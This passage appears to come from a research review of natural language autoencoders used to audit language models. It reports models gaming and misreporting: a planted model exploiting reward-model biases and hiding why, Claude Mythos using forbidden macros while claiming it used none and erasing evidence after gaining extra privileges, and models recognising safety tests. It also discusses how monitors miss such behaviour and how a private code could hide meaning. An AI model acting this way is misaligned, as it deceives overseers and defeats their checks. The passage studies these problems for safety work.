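For a harder test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. An AI agent then investigated the model and succeeded if it discovered that the model was knowingly exploiting such biases.

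According to Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the model's training data. Agents with other interpretability tools won less than 3%. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions, and found a mention of known reward model biases.

The researchers trained the NLA on generic text that did not mention the study, but they started it from the planted model's own weights. The verbalizer's weights therefore contained some information about the study before it read any activations. The result also depended on the layer. Explanations from an NLA trained just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not what connected them. An auditor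 who did not know which layer to use could have chosen the wrong one.

Other experiments suggest that NLAs can find secrets in models they were not trained on. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of its Taboo version and had an NLA describe the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of the Taboo models.

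Success with planted secrets may not carry over to behavior that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behavior from ordinary use and found its causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misjudged the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model misjudged the range in 1 of 30. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit would change a model's behavior. Opus did no better with an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder (a tool that splits activations into a small number of learned features) than with the conversation alone.

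The NLA's output usually mentioned both the feature the edit changed and the resulting behavior, but it stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. This is stronger evidence against using NLAs to explain why a model acts as it does than against using them to learn what it has detected, and a guard mainly needs to know whether the predictor has detected the photograph.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

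Anthropic used NLAs before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, mainly to see whether the model recognized safety tests without saying so. A model that recognizes a test might behave well only because it is being tested. In one simulation, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and did not mention a test in its reasoning, but an NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

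To measure test awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the NLA describe the activations at 50 random points in each of the model's responses, then used another model to check each description for signs that the model suspected a test. They marked a transcript if at least one description showed such signs. Anthropic reports signs of awareness on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions, compared with under 1% of real conversations. On seven of the 16 evaluations, this method marked more than 5% of transcripts while the model never mentioned a test.

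The percentages depend heavily on the marking rule. If the checker wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, then across 50 descriptions per transcript it would wrongly mark about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, the model openly mentioned being tested more often than the NLA detected it, apparently because the 50 points seldom fell on the relevant sentence. The researchers therefore use the figures only for comparison, not as estimates of how strongly the model believed anything.

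No record exists of what Opus 4.6 believed, so they tested whether the measure moved as a belief would.

| Check | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compare tests with real use | More signs of awareness on most tests | Tests differ from real use in many other ways |
| Add or subtract a direction associated with being tested | Awareness rose or fell on all six tests | The NLA reads the same activations that the researchers altered |
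| Rewrite the prompts to be more realistic | Awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11 tests | Several differences were within the noise |

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but object that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would have passed the same three checks. The SWE-bench figure is especially open to this reading, since a model can recognize a famous benchmark's format without concluding that someone is grading it now. The checks are better evidence that the model represents something typical of tests than that it believes it is in one.

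Two other findings from the audit have firmer support, because the descriptions pointed to facts that researchers could confirm in another way. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Descriptions referred to the user as Russian long before the model wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples that paired translated English prompts with answers left in the original language.

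In the second case, they gave Opus 4.6 a calculator tool rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that result, a relevant fact missing from its answer. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, showed the same thing.

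### Audits of later models

Anthropic also used NLAs on Claude Mythos Preview. During training, the model received a task that forbade macros, used one anyway, and added a line to its program saying it had used none. The NLA descriptions called this line a way to mislead a grader, although the model's own output contained no such reasoning. Bazzani and Mossing, citing Anthropic's 2026 system cards, describe another case where an early version of the model found a way to gain extra computer privileges and then removed the evidence. The descriptions called the removal an attempt to avoid detection. While training Claude Opus 4.8, researchers likewise found cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned.

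The two Mythos transcripts show what the model did, and the descriptions add a motive, which is harder to confirm, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a simpler case. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a formula in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. They then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

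The edited text therefore corresponded to something that influenced the choice. Šekrst and Geld point out that this could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward certain outputs, since the edit would have the same effect in each case. The experiment was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the behavior through Anthropic's public interface.

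### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than specifics, and when they recurred at several nearby points. They recommend reading for themes and confirming any finding by other means.

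In their NLAs, the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased in NLAs for three families of open models, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behavior. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reversed specific claims one at a time to test whether they affected the reconstruction. In an NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, only about 2% of them had a detectable effect.

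Developers can reduce the errors they can detect. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage of training in which a judge rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones, which substantially improved accuracy. When they applied the penalty throughout training, the descriptions became vague. But the judge can check only claims about the text, such as "the passage concerns Korean history", so the training does not supervise claims about the model's intentions, such as "the model is trying to mislead a grader".

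### What the describer adds

The verbalizer is a complete language model, so it can draw conclusions that the activation doesn't contain. Its warm-start training also used guesses, which Claude made by reading each text and imagining what a language model would be "thinking" at that point. The verbalizer could therefore continue to simulate Claude, reporting what an informed reader would expect a model to think.

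*How robust are natural language autoencoders?* tested how much the guesses matter by using entirely implausible ones in the first stage of training an NLA. After training, 99.3% of the NLA's statements were still implausible, yet it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary NLA. Training for reconstruction had done very little to correct what the NLA learned in the first stage.

Descriptions depend on the activation to some extent. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to Taboo models with the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". The models were built on the same base and received the same text, but the descriptions named a different word for each model at 14% to 27% of positions. Neither the text nor the verbalizer's general knowledge could have produced three different words, so the information must have come from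 the activations.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) examines how much a reader can learn from such text. Another model wrote a true account of a conversation and false versions that changed one or two claims, such as "trademark" to "copyright". A judge then ranked the accounts using different kinds of evidence. Denamganaï measured how far each kind moved the judge's score from its level with mismatched evidence toward that of a perfect ranking.

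When given the conversation itself, the judge covered 92% to 100% of that distance. With NLA descriptions, it covered 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. With an activation oracle's answers instead, it covered 19%. Readers could usually tell which conversation a description came from, but could seldom tell a true account of it from a similar false one. In the vault example, a description might clearly convey that a camera faces a diamond but not that a photograph covers the lens.

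Denamganaï also tested a fact that cannot be determined from the conversation alone, namely whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A linear probe trained on labels could detect this from the activations, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. An auditor who took that omission as evidence that the hint had no effect would have been wrong.

### Words that mean something else

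A verbalizer and reconstructor trained together might also develop a private code. To check for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the exact wording carried little of the information.

These checks would miss a code in which the words consistently mean something else. Suppose the verbalizer writes "the diamond is safe" whenever the activation represents a stolen diamond, and the reconstructor reads the sentence in that sense. A French translation would preserve the swap, and the activation would come back intact. Denamganaï proves the general point in one line. Let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and σ any one-to-one relabeling of texts. If the verbalizer applies σ to its output and the reconstructor undoes it, then

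(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

The round trip and every score based on it are unchanged, but a person reading the relabeled text would draw different conclusions. So no reconstruction score can guarantee that the text means what it appears to mean.

The proof does not show that training produces such codes, and the warm start makes it unlikely that a code would completely replace the words' ordinary meanings. Some experiments also suggest that the words keep those meanings. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", then steered the model with the resulting difference. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time, which would be hard to explain if "mouse" had a private meaning. In Denamganaï's tests, a reconstructor from another model family did as well as the original reconstructor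 on the Qwen descriptions but worse on the Gemma descriptions, which suggests that the Gemma describer and its reconstructor shared some private conventions.

Such experiments can confirm what a word means only when researchers know what effect that meaning should have. For example, they know that a model planning to write "mouse" will write "mouse". It is much less clear how a model's behavior should differ if "the diamond is safe" really means "the diamond looks safe".

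### What reconstruction error leaves out

Unlike the other methods, reconstruction error seems to measure how much a description leaves out. With an FVE of 0.7, 30% of the variance is missing. Part of that could consist of beliefs that no sentence expresses, but the FVE does not distinguish these from beliefs that the verbalizer could have described but omitted, the effects of a limit on text length, or the reconstructor's errors in decoding a good description.

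FVE also measures variance rather than importance. A feature of the activation might be 1 when a plan involves tampering and 0 otherwise. If tampering occurs in one run in 1,000, the feature's variance is 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.001. An equally large feature that is present in half of all runs has a variance of 0.25. Leaving tampering out of every description would therefore lower the FVE about 250 times less than leaving out the common feature, and an NLA with an FVE of 0.99 could still never mention tampering.

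The reconstruction error covers only the chosen activation. An NLA usually reads one layer at one position, but for six Taboo models, Bazzani and Mossing recovered the secret word more reliably from an earlier layer than from the one the NLA was trained on. Giving the verbalizer activations from 28 layers at once helped with these models, but the reconstructor still had to rebuild only one of those activations.

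A low error does not prove that the text contains the model's latent knowledge, because the reconstructor can compute some of the missing information itself. The reconstructor is a copy of the target's early layers, so if the description quoted the whole input, the reconstructor could in principle repeat the target's computation and arrive at the same activation. In the vault, the verbalizer might list the planned actions exactly, and the reconstructor would then derive the photograph trick from the list. The error would be close to zero, but a guard who read the list would see only a series of harmless-looking actions.

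Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limit descriptions to under 500 tokens and train on longer texts, so a description can't copy the whole text. But a partial copy can still explain much of the variance in the activations. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA that received activations from those 12 positions reached about 0.8, and its descriptions quoted an average of 11 consecutive tokens from the text.

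Reconstruction error may be more useful for comparing plans than for scoring the whole method. If the predictor's activations can be reconstructed well from the descriptions of most plans but not from those of one plan, the predictor may be representing something that the text leaves out, and the guard has a reason to inspect the room. Unfamiliar footage could also raise the error. The error would stay low if a plan's description copied enough of the input to reconstruct the activations.
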